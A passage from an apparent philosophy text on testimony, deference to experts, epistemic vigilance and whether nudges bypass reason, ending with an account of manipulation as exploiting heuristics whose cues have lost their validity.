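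He then makes the stronger claim that a layperson is often more rational to defer to an expert than to think for herself. An expert who has studied a question at length is less likely to be wrong about it than someone who has not. A patient who follows her own view over her cardiologist's is replacing a better judgement with a worse one. She can ask other doctors whether the cardiologist is any good, but then she is relying on them. She can also raise objections, but only someone with the relevant training can tell whether they succeed. She may therefore have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems good to her.

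Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors that measured how often a certain kind of particle appeared in collisions. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and one 40-member group spent about 60 person-years analysing a third of it. Many of the 99 would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. If good reasoning required each person to examine the evidence for herself, none of them would have been reasoning well about the result they published.

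Hardwig allows several exceptions. A layperson may refuse to defer if she has reason to think the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. If the best experts disagree, she should suspend judgement where she can. If she can't find out who the experts are, she can't rationally defer. He also admits that a careful person will sometimes fall for a phony, and that she will expose only the more obvious ones by asking questions.

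These concessions are important because Hardwig's argument shows only that deferring to a real expert is better than guessing. In practice, the patient has to decide whom to defer to without the knowledge to test the candidates directly. Hardwig says that she should not even read up on her problem and then make her own diagnosis, which goes too far if it discourages her from reading at all. By reading, she might learn that specialists disagree or that her doctor profits from the treatment, and by his own account both are reasons not to defer. This would help her judge the source, which she can often do better than she can judge the medicine.

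### Epistemic vigilance

Sperber, the psychologist Hugo Mercier and their colleagues think that people judge their sources all the time. They claim that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for epistemic vigilance, meaning alertness to the risk that others will misinform them, by accident or on purpose. Their argument is partly evolutionary. A speaker wants to produce some effect in the hearer, and a falsehood will often do this as well as the truth. Without a defence, hearers might lose more by listening than they gained. Yet people rely heavily on communication, so they can presumably adjust their trust well enough to benefit from it on average.

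Vigilance is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but they also track where others are heading, usually without thinking about it, and pay more attention when someone behaves oddly. In conversation, hearers look for signs that a speaker is competent and well-meaning. A speaker's competence and goodwill can both vary with the topic and the occasion. Someone might rely on Joan's opinion of Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one.

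Some of the evidence comes from studies of children that Sperber and colleagues review. Infants of 16 months noticed when someone used a familiar word wrongly. Three-year-olds preferred informants who had been accurate before and who seemed benevolent, and four-year-olds could predict that a dishonest informant would say something false.

Adults form impressions of a source very quickly. Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov showed people photographs of faces, either for a tenth of a second or with no time limit, and asked them to rate each person on several traits. Trustworthiness ratings from the two conditions had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for attractiveness and 0.52 for both competence and aggressiveness. People apparently start looking for signs of trustworthiness as soon as they see a face. But the experiment shows only that hurried and unhurried judgements agree, and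 both could be wrong about the person in the photograph.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues had reached a less flattering conclusion, that people automatically believe what they hear and reject it only afterwards, if at all. They told participants they would be learning words of Hopi, a Native American language, and showed them sentences such as "A Monishna is a star". After each sentence, the experimenters signalled whether it was true or false, sometimes distracting the participants as they took in the signal. As Gilbert's team had predicted, distraction led people to remember false sentences as true.

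Sperber and colleagues object that the participants in Gilbert's experiments had no reason to care which statements were false. Nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star, so keeping track was hardly worth the effort. Uri Hasson and two colleagues ran similar experiments with sentences such as "Patrick is a good father", which tell people something interesting if they are false, and found that participants did not accept them automatically. This is a good reply to Gilbert, but it shows only that people don't believe everything automatically, not that they are good at deciding what to believe.

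### Detecting lies and the dispute over gullibility

Studies of lie detection fit Sperber and Fricker's views less well. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 judges tried to tell lies from truths in real time without training or special aids. On average the judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They correctly classified 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) discusses one common explanation, that people have a false stereotype of how liars behave. Sperber and colleagues add that liars, even three-year-olds, seem able to minimise the outward signs of lying.

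A rough calculation shows how little such a skill would help. Suppose a hearer receives 100 statements, 10 of them lies. If she believes them all, 90 per cent of what she accepts is honest. If she believes only those she judges honest, and is as accurate as the average judge in these studies, she accepts about 55 of the 90 honest statements and 5 of the 10 lies. About 91 per cent of what she accepts is then honest, but she has rejected 35 honest statements to avoid 5 lies.

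*In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian 2010) uses this research against Fricker, who supposes that few people are expert liars and that insincerity very often shows in a speaker's manner. If that were so, hearers who monitored speakers would have good independent grounds for trusting the ones who passed. Michaelian argues that monitoring is about as reliable as blind trust, and no better at ensuring that the hearer would have withheld belief if the speaker had been lying. Even granting a generous average accuracy of 57 per cent would not change the calculation much.

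This seems a serious problem for Fricker's view of sincerity. It is less damaging to vigilance in general, because the experiments leave out much of the evidence people normally use. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) note that catching a lie often takes time and requires objective evidence or information from third parties. Participants watching a stranger in a laboratory cannot check a claim as they might check a builder's excuse, by telephoning the supplier. The experiments also provide little evidence about whether people can recognise competence, or whether they become more careful when a speaker has something to gain. Michaelian himself rejects the conclusion that nobody learns anything from testimony, partly because of research on how people discover lies outside the laboratory.

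The philosopher Neil Levy accepts that people are worse at detecting deception than they think, but denies that they should become more suspicious. One of his examples in *In Trust We Trust* (Levy, 2022) is an anonymous Twitter account that supposedly belonged to an anthropology professor. In 2020 a neuroscientist announced that the professor had died of COVID-19, and later admitted to having invented her. Some of the academics who had been fooled said they should have known. The account had, for instance, used stock photographs and asked for donations through the neuroscientist's payment account. Levy replies that a real professor afraid of her employer might have done the same to hide her identity. Because most behaviour is ambiguous, people who start looking for signs of deceit find them everywhere, and end up rejecting more honest speakers than frauds.

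Levy also thinks that people are vigilant without knowing it. He argues that if they trusted everyone, dishonest people would exploit them so widely that trusting others would stop being worthwhile, yet trust has survived. But trust could also survive because most speakers are honest, whether from habit, affection or fear of being found out later. Hearers would then be fairly gullible but still end up with mostly true beliefs. Someone's saying a thing would be a cue of high validity to its truth, much as recognising a city's name is a cue to its size.

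The evidence does not settle how much hearers check what they are told and how much they rely on speakers' honesty. Sperber and colleagues acknowledge that everyday vigilance needs much more research. Either way, it is usually reasonable to take people's word. But a gullible hearer who moved among less honest speakers would have little protection, while a vigilant one might adjust.

### How a belief taken on trust can answer to reasons

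A defender of the bypassing test might accept all this and still argue that trusting the right people is different from reasoning about the question. Hardwig nearly agrees. He thinks a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are good reasons to believe what the expert says, but not evidence that it is true. For example, the evidence that smoking causes cancer doesn't get stronger when one more person learns that the experts accept it.

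This is correct about the case as a whole, but it does not describe the layperson's position. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the carburettor is making her car stall. Her mechanic blames the carburettor nine times in ten when it is at fault, and one time in ten when it is not. If he blames it now, the probability that it is at fault becomes:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79

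So his verdict is strong evidence for her, even if she doesn't know what a carburettor does. It would add little for a second mechanic who had already taken the engine apart and seen everything the first one saw.

Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how good a judgement or a body of evidence is. Levy (2022), in *Bad Beliefs*, argues that people rely on it constantly and that deferring to others is often a rational response to it, even when it leads them astray. His example is a tourist who gets lost because pranksters have tampered with the map from the tourist office. If the tourist had no grounds for suspicion, the map is at fault, not the reasoning. On Burge's account, as Graham explains it, a hearer whose judgement is working normally likewise remains entitled to believe even a habitual liar, provided she has no reason to think anything is wrong.

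A patient who takes two tablets because her pharmacist told her to has not thought about pharmacology. But she would probably hesitate if she learned that the pharmacist had lost his licence or earned a commission on the tablets. Her belief therefore depends on facts that bear on whether the advice is good, and she would revise it if she found out that she had those facts wrong. Gorin lists adjusting one's attitudes to new information as a rational capacity, and she can exercise that capacity without weighing an argument about the dose.

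Some trust is not responsive to reasons in this way. A guru's follower may still believe him after learning that he lied about his past, invented his miracles and spent the donations on cars. If the guru made his followers unable to take such discoveries into account, it is much more plausible to say that he bypassed their reason than to say the same of a pharmacist who gives the dose without explaining it.

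## The view that nudges give reasons

A patient who follows her pharmacist's instruction has at least heard and understood it. Nudges, by contrast, often change what people do without their noticing, so philosophers commonly use them as examples of influence that bypasses reason. If nudges engage reason after all, the bypassing test fails on cases it seemed to fit well.

The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein popularised nudging in a 2008 book. Critics objected that nudges bypass people's reasoning and so threaten their autonomy, or ability to govern themselves. Thaler and Sunstein answered that such influences are unavoidable. Some food has to be at eye level in a cafeteria, and some pension contribution rate has to apply to workers who never choose one, so the food and the rate may as well be good ones. Levy (2019), in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, points out that both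 sides assume nudges bypass reason, and argues that this assumption is false.

### Levy's argument

Levy starts by defining a reasoning mechanism as any mental process whose function is to respond appropriately to reasons. A reason is a consideration for or against an action or a belief. People respond appropriately to a reason when it changes how inclined they are to act, or how confident they are in a belief, to a degree that reflects how good the reason is.

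The definition does not include consciousness or effort. It also allows for mistakes, because a thing can have a function and sometimes fail to perform it, just as a smoke alarm is still a device for detecting fires even if burnt toast sometimes sets it off.

With this definition in place, Levy's argument goes roughly as follows.

1. People tend to take a default, the framing of an option or its place on a list as a sign that someone recommends it.
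2. A recommendation is higher-order evidence. If a competent person picked a contribution rate for the staff, that is some evidence that the rate suits them.
3. It is often rational to follow recommendations, just as it is often rational to accept other testimony, and it makes no difference if the recommendation is unspoken.
4. So the processes that respond to defaults, frames and list order have the function of responding to reasons.
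5. So nudges that work through these processes do not bypass reasoning.

A doctor who wants her patient to refuse a treatment might say that 10 per cent of patients die rather than that 90 per cent survive. A patient who takes this wording as a hint of what the doctor thinks best has some reason to be moved by it, although psychologists often call it irrational to choose differently when only the wording has changed. Similarly, a diner who orders the fish because the waiter recommended it is not irrational merely because he would have ordered the lamb if the waiter had recommended that.

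Levy claims only that nudges typically work by giving reasons. He makes a possible exception for priming, in which exposure to, say, a word or an image influences what a person does next, because it is hard to tell whether priming gives people evidence or just biases their thinking. His claim is still stronger than the objection to the bypassing test requires. The objection requires only that some influences work without deliberation while leaving people reasoning well, and Levy thinks that most nudges do.

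### Whether people read defaults as advice

The first step of the argument is a psychological claim, and some direct evidence supports it. In four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving, McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006, *Recommendations implicit in policy defaults*) found that policymakers can reveal their attitudes through the default they choose, and that people take the default to be the recommended course of action.

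The philosopher Thomas Douglas, in *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, describes perhaps the most direct test among these experiments. Participants chose between two options. Some saw one option presented as the default, while others saw neither presented that way. Those who had a default were more likely to say they chose as they did because it was "what the experimenters wanted".

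This supports Levy only in part, because wanting someone to do something is different from advising them to do it. A car dealer wants customers to buy the extended warranty, but customers would be unwise to treat this as evidence that they need one. Participants who went along with the experimenters may have been deferring to their judgement or just being obliging.

McKenzie and colleagues say that perceived recommendations partly explain the effect of defaults, and research on pensions also suggests a mixture of causes. *The Effect of Default Options on Retirement Savings*, a summary from the American National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), compares three ways of enrolling workers. Under "quick enrolment", workers have to opt in, but the plan offers them a preset contribution rate and investment mix. More workers join than under standard enrolment, but fewer than under automatic enrolment.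 NBER concludes that simplifying the decision helps but that problems of self-control also matter. Levy could reply that automatic enrolment conveys more clearly that the employer thinks workers should join. Still, some of those who end up in the plan are probably there because they never got round to the paperwork, not because they took the default as advice.

NBER finds substantial evidence that workers see defaults as endorsements. For example, they invest more of their own contributions in their company's stock when the employer pays its matching contribution in stock. Levy describes this kind of inference, but it is not obviously a good one. The employer may have its own reasons for paying in stock, and workers who hold a lot of it could lose their jobs and savings together.

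Scott Aberegg and two colleagues ran an experiment on lung specialists that shows how hard it can be to tell advice from inertia. They described a patient and asked one group whether they would order a CT scan, and 54 per cent said yes. They told another group that someone had already ordered a scan that had not yet taken place, and only 29 per cent cancelled it. So 71 per cent let the scan go ahead, 17 percentage points more than would have ordered one themselves.

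Aberegg and his colleagues thought this was a bias, because whether a patient needs a scan should depend on the clinical facts and not on an emergency doctor's earlier order. Levy replies that the order is relevant, since another qualified doctor's judgement is evidence about what the patient needs. Levy seems right on this point, because the emergency doctor might have noticed something that the written description left out.

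But the result fits both explanations. The specialists may have given some weight to a colleague's opinion, or they may have preferred to leave things as they were. They may also have wanted to avoid blame for cancelling a scan that would have found something. A study could separate these explanations by telling some specialists that an experienced colleague had ordered the scan, and others that the hospital's software had ordered one for every patient that day. If both groups cancelled equally rarely, it would be hard to argue that they were treating the order as evidence.

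Douglas makes a related criticism, distinguishing between perceiving a recommendation and recognising one. Suppose that whenever a woman finds a receipt on the ground, she assumes someone dropped it to recommend the shop. She perceives a recommendation each time, but she does not recognise one even when someone did drop the receipt for that purpose, because she would have assumed the same if nobody had.

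Douglas sees little sign that people do this with nudges that make an option more noticeable. In a field experiment that Floor Kroese and colleagues ran at a train station, only 3 of 91 people exposed to a nudge that repositioned food could identify it afterwards. The nudge was also equally effective whether or not the researchers disclosed its purpose. If customers were responding to a recommendation, one might expect them to respond more strongly when they learned that it was deliberate. The simplest explanation is that people took the food they saw first, though they may have already assumed that the arrangement was deliberate, or disclosure may have put some people off while strengthening the effect on others.

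### Tiredness, inflexibility and a changed world

People rely more on defaults and other shortcuts when they are tired, stressed or doing several things at once, which suggests that nudges exploit mental laziness. Levy answers that distraction temporarily makes people less expert, and that they should give more weight to advice when they are less able to judge for themselves. Someone filling in a tax return at midnight may be wise to trust her accountant's figures over her own arithmetic. But this defence works only if tired people still care whose advice they are following. If they followed good and worthless defaults equally readily, laziness would be the better explanation.

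Another complaint is that fast thinking is inflexible. For example, a rubber snake can look frightening to someone who knows it is rubber. Levy replies that conclusions reached by slow thinking can be just as inflexible. Many people cannot find the flaw in a skilled climate sceptic's argument, and it still seems convincing to them even though they know its conclusion is false. In both cases the person can override the impression. Levy adds that people with good reason to ignore a nudge usually do.

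He also cites experiments in which deliberation made people's judgements worse. Thinking about their reasons made people less accurate at predicting basketball results, and made their opinions of jams differ more from experts' opinions. Skilled handball players chose worse moves when they had more time. These findings show that fast thinking can be intelligent, especially in people with practice. They are weaker evidence about pension defaults, since few people choose a pension often enough to become good at it.

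Finally, some of our shortcuts may have evolved for conditions that no longer exist. In a small group it made sense to be alarmed by any report of violence, because the violence was probably nearby. People who watch the news now hear such reports daily, and they tend to overestimate the risk of terrorism and underestimate that of heart disease. Levy accepts this, but says that slow reasoning also fails when it starts from bad information, such as a false news story. He thinks the problem in both cases is that a reasoning mechanism has received bad reasons.

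So none of these features separates fast thinking from slow thinking as sharply as critics of nudges suppose. This helps the objection by removing several grounds for thinking that an influence that works quickly must bypass reason. But the fact that slow thinking has the same faults does not show that any particular nudge gives people a reason.

### Ballots in random order

Candidates at the top of a ballot paper gain a small advantage. In Australia, where voting is compulsory and voters must number every candidate, some people number them from top to bottom. Australians call this the donkey vote, and by one estimate it makes up 0.7 per cent of the total, enough to decide some seats. The philosopher John Doris uses the ballot order effect as an example of behaviour whose cause people would not accept as a reason for it.

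Australian officials draw the order of names on the ballot by lot, so it carries no recommendation. According to Levy, voters probably treat the first name as recommended anyway, and a reasoning mechanism misfires when they do. But if the mechanism misfires, the voters have not received a reason. They have only used a process that responds to reasons in other circumstances. The case therefore contradicts the claim that nudges give reasons, though not the weaker claim that they engage a reasoning mechanism.

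Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, doubts that Levy has justified even the weaker claim. Saying that a process has misfired requires an independent account of what the process is and what it is for. Levy relies on the usual description of fast thinking, which Parmer considers a list of symptoms. Without a better account, Levy could attribute every success to the mechanism's function and dismiss every failure as a misfire.

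Levy himself mentions that some people cast donkey votes because they do not care who wins or resent having to vote, and numbering down the page is the easiest way to finish. This would also help explain why ballot order has more effect on voters who know little about the candidates. Levy reads that pattern as a sign that people ignore the order when they have better information. Each explanation may be true of some voters.

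Parmer thinks that people can nevertheless reason well while following a nudge. He suggests that people who accept a default may be using a rule like "if you lack the information to make an informed choice, do nothing". This rule is good when an expert has set the default as advice, and bad when a salesman has set it or it came about by accident. To reason well, people must also be able to abandon the rule when they see reason to. Parmer knew of no study that had directly tested whether seeing such a reason stops a nudge from working.

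In the pension case, one worker might think, "I know nothing about pensions, and the company's advisers presumably do". She is deferring to them, and would probably look into the matter if she heard that they were incompetent. Another worker never opens the letter. Both contribute at the default rate, so the enrolment figures cannot show how many workers reasoned about the choice and how many did not.

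Rankings produced by software raise a similar question. Schmidt and Engelen (2020) warn in *The ethics of nudging* that machine-learning systems may select what people see in ways that nobody can explain, even afterwards. The first item in such a ranking is not there by accident, but someone who takes it for a recommendation may be wrong to assume that the system selected it for its quality.

### How much nudges change

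Schmidt and Engelen argue that most nudges are easy to resist, because they affect few people. They would count a 10 per cent increase in a cafeteria's apple sales as a success. If 22 customers in 100 now take an apple instead of 20, the nudge has changed what 2 in 100 eat. Defaults can have much larger effects, particularly where people lack information and the choice is confusing.

The average effect of nudges is hard to estimate. Schmidt and Engelen acknowledge that many nudges fail, but think enough work to make the approach worthwhile. Parmer mentions a 2011 UK House of Lords inquiry, which found little evidence that attempts to change behaviour, including nudges, had worked across whole populations, although some had worked in short, controlled experiments. Published results will also tend to exaggerate the effects if journals prefer studies in which the nudge worked.

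A small average effect is reassuring about nudging as a policy, but it is weak evidence about whether nudges bypass reason. The two customers who took an apple might have been the two least able to resist. If a subliminal advertisement led only 2 viewers in 100 to buy a cola, it would still have bypassed the reason of those two.

### Schmidt's argument from ecological rationality

Andreas Schmidt defends nudges without claiming that they give reasons. Douglas explains that Schmidt answers both the charge that nudges work through irrational processes and the separate charge that they make people less rational than they would otherwise be. One charge can be true without the other. For example, a shopkeeper who moves the fruit to the front of a display may exploit customers' habit of grabbing whatever is nearest without making that habit any worse.

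Schmidt answers the first charge by arguing that many of the heuristics behind nudges are what Gigerenzer and his colleagues would call ecologically rational. His more original answer, to the second charge, is that if rationality depends on the fit between a person, her way of deciding and her environment, changing the environment can improve the fit. A good nudge does this, so it can make people more rational.

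Suppose that 100 workers always keep the default pension contribution rate. Their employer sets it at 3 per cent, which suits 30 of them, and later raises it to 8 per cent, which suits 70. Keeping the default now works well for most of them. By Schmidt's standard their decisions have become more rational, although none of them has learned anything or thought about pensions.

It seems odd to give the workers any credit for this. They resemble the robots that Boudry and colleagues imagine, whose simple rules succeed because an engineer chose them to suit the planet. Schmidt could answer that a person's reasoning always depends partly on her surroundings. How well the shopper does by trusting a seal also depends on what a medical association did. But the shopper has learned what the seal stands for and could stop trusting it. A worker who keeps the default only out of habit has learned nothing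 comparable, even if the habit serves her well.

Schmidt and Engelen add that private companies already arrange many of the settings in which people choose, often to make them eat or spend too much. Public nudges could counteract this. Governments should still often prefer education where it would do more for people's rational agency, and in some cases could use boosts, which improve people's skill at deciding.

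Another difficulty is how broadly to define a person's environment. Douglas imagines a prison cafeteria where the staff put the healthiest food at eye level. Whether it is rational to take whatever catches one's eye may depend on whether we consider cafeterias in general or just this one. It may also depend on whether shops usually arrange food to please customers or to make restocking easier. This difficulty affects Schmidt's first answer more than his second. Even if taking the most noticeable food is usually a poor rule, the staff have made it a better one for prisoners who want to be healthy.

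### The thirst drug

In Douglas's main example, a prison cafeteria is so cool that prisoners drink little water. To improve their health, the staff spray the air with a hormone that causes thirst and that the body naturally produces when short of water. They tell the prisoners what they are doing and why, but the prisoners have nowhere else to eat. The spray leads some prisoners to take a cup of water they would not otherwise have taken.

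Schmidt's argument seems to justify spraying the prisoners with the drug. Thirst is usually a reliable guide to when to drink, so the drug does not work through an irrational process. It also makes the prisoners' thirst a better guide in this cafeteria, so by Schmidt's standard it makes them more rational. Yet spraying people with a drug without their consent does not seem to treat them as rational agents. If the argument justifies the spray as well as placing salad at eye level, it may justify too much.

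Saying that the drug acts on the prisoners' bodies and not on their minds doesn't distinguish it from speech, which also acts on the body, by vibrating the listener's eardrums. Looking only at the last step before the decision doesn't help either, since a thirsty prisoner may think carefully about whether to drink some water.

A more promising reply is that the drug gives the prisoners no reason to drink. Staff do give a reason when they mention that spinach is full of vitamins or put a picture of a healthy heart beside the salad. They can also create a new reason by offering extra time in the games room to anyone who eats well. But moving the salad to eye level does not obviously give a reason either, so Schmidt would need Levy's argument, or something like it, to defend the nudge.

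Levy might say that the arrangement of the food conveys a recommendation, but Douglas doubts that the prisoners recognise one. Levy might instead say that it simply conveys that they have a reason to choose the salad, provided that their response depends on whether they really have one. Douglas answers that the drug could meet this condition too. If it worked much better on more dehydrated prisoners, their response would depend closely on how much reason they had to drink.

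Defenders of nudges can accept the comparison and still say that the spray is wrong because, for example, it interferes with the prisoners' bodies without their consent. Douglas himself notes that it may infringe a right to bodily integrity. This position is reasonable, but it requires them to admit that the spray is no worse than the salad as far as reason is concerned.

They could also look at what happens when people learn more. If a worker keeps the default because she takes it for expert advice, and then discovers that a clerk picked it at random, she loses her reason for keeping it. A prisoner who learns about the drug still feels thirsty, though she may decide not to drink. This test separates the drug from a default that works as advice. But it groups the salad with the drug, contrary to their view, at least if the salad works just by catching the eye, because people still notice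 food at eye level when they know why it is there. So Levy's argument is more convincing for defaults than for nudges that work by making something conspicuous, and only for people who take the default as advice.

### Improving people's reasoning and respecting it

The philosopher Grant Rozeboom agrees with Schmidt that nudges often make people more rational, and thinks they often make them more self-governing too. But he denies that this is the same as treating them as rational. On Douglas's reading, the worry is that a nudge may fail to recognise a person's rational authority, roughly her standing to decide for herself.

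Suppose a man moves the biscuits to a high shelf because he thinks his wife eats too many. She has been trying to eat fewer, so her habits now fit her goals better. She might still reasonably resent the move, because he managed her instead of talking to her. If she had asked him to move them, she would have no complaint, although the shelf would have had the same effect on what she ate.

An article in IESE Insight, a business school's publication, similarly distinguishes two kinds of people who design choices. Some care only about the outcome, and are satisfied if a person makes the right choice for the wrong reasons. Others also care about how the person arrives at it. This seems a fair criticism of some nudges, but it does not show that the bypassing test works, because Rozeboom's complaint is about how one person treats another and can apply even when the nudge has improved the other person's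 reasoning.

In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, Levy also gives a narrower defence, of "nudges to reason", which make people more responsive to genuine evidence. For example, a health department might ask a trusted local nurse, rather than a minister people distrust, to present the statistics on a vaccine. Levy argues that at least some such nudges do not bypass people's capacity to deliberate, because they appeal to mechanisms that are part of it. He concludes that these nudges do not threaten autonomy.

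Geoff Keeling replies that Levy fails to show that nudges to reason respect autonomy. It is possible to influence someone without bypassing her reason and still fail to respect her autonomy. Gorin's James, for example, who drives his cousin to suicide with good arguments for atheism, engages his cousin's reason throughout. The nurse is much easier to defend, but this is partly because she is honest and the audience would probably not mind learning why the department chose her.

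### Bad nudges and lies

Levy accepts that some nudges are harmful, such as a bad default or a misleading frame. But he argues that these bypass reason no more than lies do. In his view, they undermine people's autonomy by giving them bad reasons, while good nudges support it in the same way as good arguments. He even suggests that we may be obliged to nudge people where a badly designed setting would otherwise lead them astray.

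Premise 6 of the objection applies to nudges. Suppose two firms enrol new workers in a pension plan at a contribution rate of 3 per cent. The first firm's advisers chose this rate because most of the staff are young and have debts to repay. The second firm has to match whatever its workers contribute, and chose 3 per cent to keep its costs down. At both firms the workers assume that someone competent picked the rate with their interests in mind, and they leave it alone. Levy can explain what is wrong at the second firm by pointing out that the workers mistake the rate for advice when it was never meant to help them. But he cannot say that the firm bypassed their reason, because they reasoned just as the workers at the first firm did. The difference lies in why each firm chose the rate, which the workers could not learn from the enrolment form.

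## The reply that manipulation uses a shortcut where it no longer works

At the first firm, the 3 per cent rate meant what the workers took it to mean, and at the second it did not. One reply to the objection, based on this difference, is that people do reason by heuristics, but an influence is manipulative when it triggers a heuristic with a cue that no longer indicates what it normally does. This can be called the validity criterion, because the cue's validity has changed.

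The reply drops the bypassing test and supplies the criterion that the test lacked. It also makes Levy's claim that bad nudges give people bad reasons somewhat more specific, because it explains what makes a cue a bad reason.

### Shortcuts and the contexts they presume

In *Evolution and the Metabolism of Error*, the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt compares heuristics to biological adaptations. Both use few resources, neither guarantees success, and both fail in systematic ways, so someone who knows how a heuristic works can predict when it will fail and often in which direction. For example, the caterpillar of the goldtail moth crawls towards light, which in spring takes it to the new leaves at the top of the plant. If an experimenter puts it in a T-shaped maze with a light at one end and leaves at the other, the same habit takes it away from its food. The experimenter hasn't changed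 the caterpillar, only separated the light from the leaves, which it usually finds together.

Wimsatt also observes that a heuristic replaces a hard problem with an easier, related one. The shopper wants to know whether a supplement is any good, but instead asks whether the bottle has the seal. A manipulator can exploit this by changing the answer to the easy question while the answer to the hard one stays the same.

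In *Hostile Epistemology*, a 2022 address, C. Thi Nguyen draws on Wimsatt's point that heuristics are efficient because they presume a particular context, and fail when that context changes. Nguyen uses "hostile epistemology" to mean the study of how features of the environment exploit people's cognitive weaknesses, and offers it as a counterweight to explanations of false belief in terms of bad intellectual character. The philosopher Quassim Cassam had described as gullible a man called Oliver, who thinks secret government agents carried out the 9/11 attacks. Nguyen replies that Oliver may have trusted an institution that faked the signs of expertise. Laypeople look for medical degrees and universities they have heard of, but they can seldom tell real signs from false ones, and they have the same trouble with the institutions behind the experts.

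Nguyen also describes a rule he uses for buying alcohol, which is that the better the graphic design, the worse the drink. It works because people with a background in marketing have started many of the new drinks companies. The rule sometimes fails, and for years it kept him from an excellent local rye whose distiller had an artist for a sibling. If enough buyers adopted the rule, companies could start designing plain labels on purpose, and buyers would then get worse drinks even though they were reasoning as well as before.

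Nguyen's most ambitious example is the feeling of clarity. People cannot investigate everything, so they must decide when to stop, and he thinks many stop when a subject feels clear. The feeling accompanies real understanding often enough to be a useful guide. But someone who does not care about the truth can design a theory for clarity alone. Nguyen got the idea from his mother, who told him that fast food tasted better than her cooking because its makers did not have to make it nutritious. Similarly, a conspiracy theory can fit many scattered facts into one scheme, while an honest historian has to leave some of them unexplained.

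Brashier and Marsh's *Judging Truth* independently supports part of this, reporting that people treat feelings such as ease of processing as evidence that a claim is true. Nguyen's own evidence that clarity makes people stop inquiring is weaker. He points out that people accept conspiracy theories and crude performance metrics without looking into them properly, but they could do so for other reasons, such as political loyalty or a manager's orders. He says it does not matter whether he has identified the right heuristic. His argument needs only that people must have some rule for when to stop inquiring and that any such rule can be abused.

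### What a person loses when a cue stops working

The arithmetic of the recognition heuristic shows how large the damage can be. Suppose the 100 objects are now brands of food supplement, and the better brands are better known because satisfied customers talk about them. A woman recognises 50 of the brands and, like the middle sister in Paris, has a recognition validity of 0.8 and a knowledge validity of 0.6. She picks the better brand in nearly 68 per cent of all pairs.

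Now the makers of the worse brands begin to advertise heavily. She still recognises 50 brands, but not the same 50, and when she recognises only one of a pair it is the better one just 40 per cent of the time. If nothing else changes, her accuracy becomes:

(2,500 × 0.4 + 1,225 × 0.5 + 1,225 × 0.6) / 4,950 ≈ 0.47

Recognition stopped giving her an advantage over someone who knows all 100 brands, and scores 60 per cent, when its validity fell below about 0.65. When it fell below about 0.45, she began to do worse than she would by tossing a coin for every pair.

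Nothing in her reasoning has changed. The validity criterion explains her failure, as ecological rationality explained her success, partly by facts outside her mind.

If she knew what had happened, she could recover some of the lost accuracy by choosing the brand she did not recognise. She would then be right in 60 per cent of the mixed pairs and about 58 per cent of all pairs. In a quiz that gave her the answers, she would soon notice that something was wrong, but people who take supplements rarely find out whether another bottle would have been better. Nguyen, borrowing a phrase from Wimsatt, says that limited beings need "error metabolism", the capacity to learn from their mistakes. A manipulator therefore has good reason to hide people's mistakes from them, for instance by teaching his followers to distrust outsiders who might point them out.

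### Who defends the criterion

Robert Cialdini's *Influence*, a popular book on the psychology of persuasion first published in 1984, comes closest to an outright defence. Cialdini thinks people often decide whether to say yes by looking at one feature of the situation, such as a product's popularity or an authority's recommendation, because these features usually point to the right choice. He considers an advertiser who truthfully says that a toothpaste is the best-selling brand an ally, because the claim gives shoppers useful evidence. His enemies include the advertiser who hires actors to pose as ordinary customers, the bartender who puts his own banknotes in the tip jar at the start of a shift, and the nightclub that keeps people queuing outside when there is plenty of room. He doesn't object to the profit motive itself, and says consumers should retaliate only against those who "falsify,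 counterfeit, or misrepresent" the evidence.

Cialdini still held this view decades later. Interviewed by Anders (2015) in *New Technologies Persuade in Old Ways*, he said that people need shortcuts and will usually do well by using them, but that shortcuts make them vulnerable to anyone who fakes the evidence. However, he was discussing whom consumers should fight, which is not quite the same question as what manipulation is.

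Porter (2024) writes explicitly about manipulators in *Manufacturing the Illusion of Epistemic Trustworthiness*. He starts from a 1995 review of research on trust, which found that people look for ability, goodwill towards them, and moral integrity in someone they might rely on. A manipulator can fake all three. The manipulator might first persuade an audience that ignoring some danger would be risky, so that they start looking for someone to trust, and then present himself as devoted to the truth. A news site run by the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones once advertised "a strong bias for telling the truth" in its slogan. Porter stresses that the people who fall for this need not be gullible, since they look for evidence of trustworthiness, as they should, and find it.

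But Porter presents this as one method of manipulation among several. Wimsatt writes about how heuristics work, not about manipulation, and Nguyen says that an environment can be hostile without anyone intending it. So several writers support the claim that manipulators often counterfeit cues. The claim that counterfeiting cues is what makes them manipulators is a reconstruction, and none of these works states it as a definition. It is also much riskier, because a claim about what manipulators often do can allow a few exceptions, but a definition has to account for them.

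Even so, the first claim has practical consequences. Porter argues that fact-checking will often fail with people who have come to trust a manipulator, and may make matters worse. He instead recommends "trust undercutting", or attacking the grounds for trusting the source. This makes sense if the belief rests on a cue. If a stranger tells the shopper that the supplement doesn't work, she has to weigh that against what she thinks is a medical association's endorsement. Learning that the seal is a copy would remove her reason for believing in the supplement.

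### Why good cues attract imitators

A seal, a white coat and a long queue are all signals, and economists and biologists have a theory of when signals stay honest. A signal is reliable when it is worth sending for those who have the quality in question and too expensive for those who do not. If B is the benefit of having people believe the signal, H its cost to an honest sender and F its cost to a fake, then only honest senders will use it when:

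H < B < F

A long warranty is a standard example of a costly signal. It costs the maker of a good washing machine little, but it costs the maker of a bad one a lot in repairs. A plain label on a bottle is a cheap signal, because it costs the same whatever the bottle contains.

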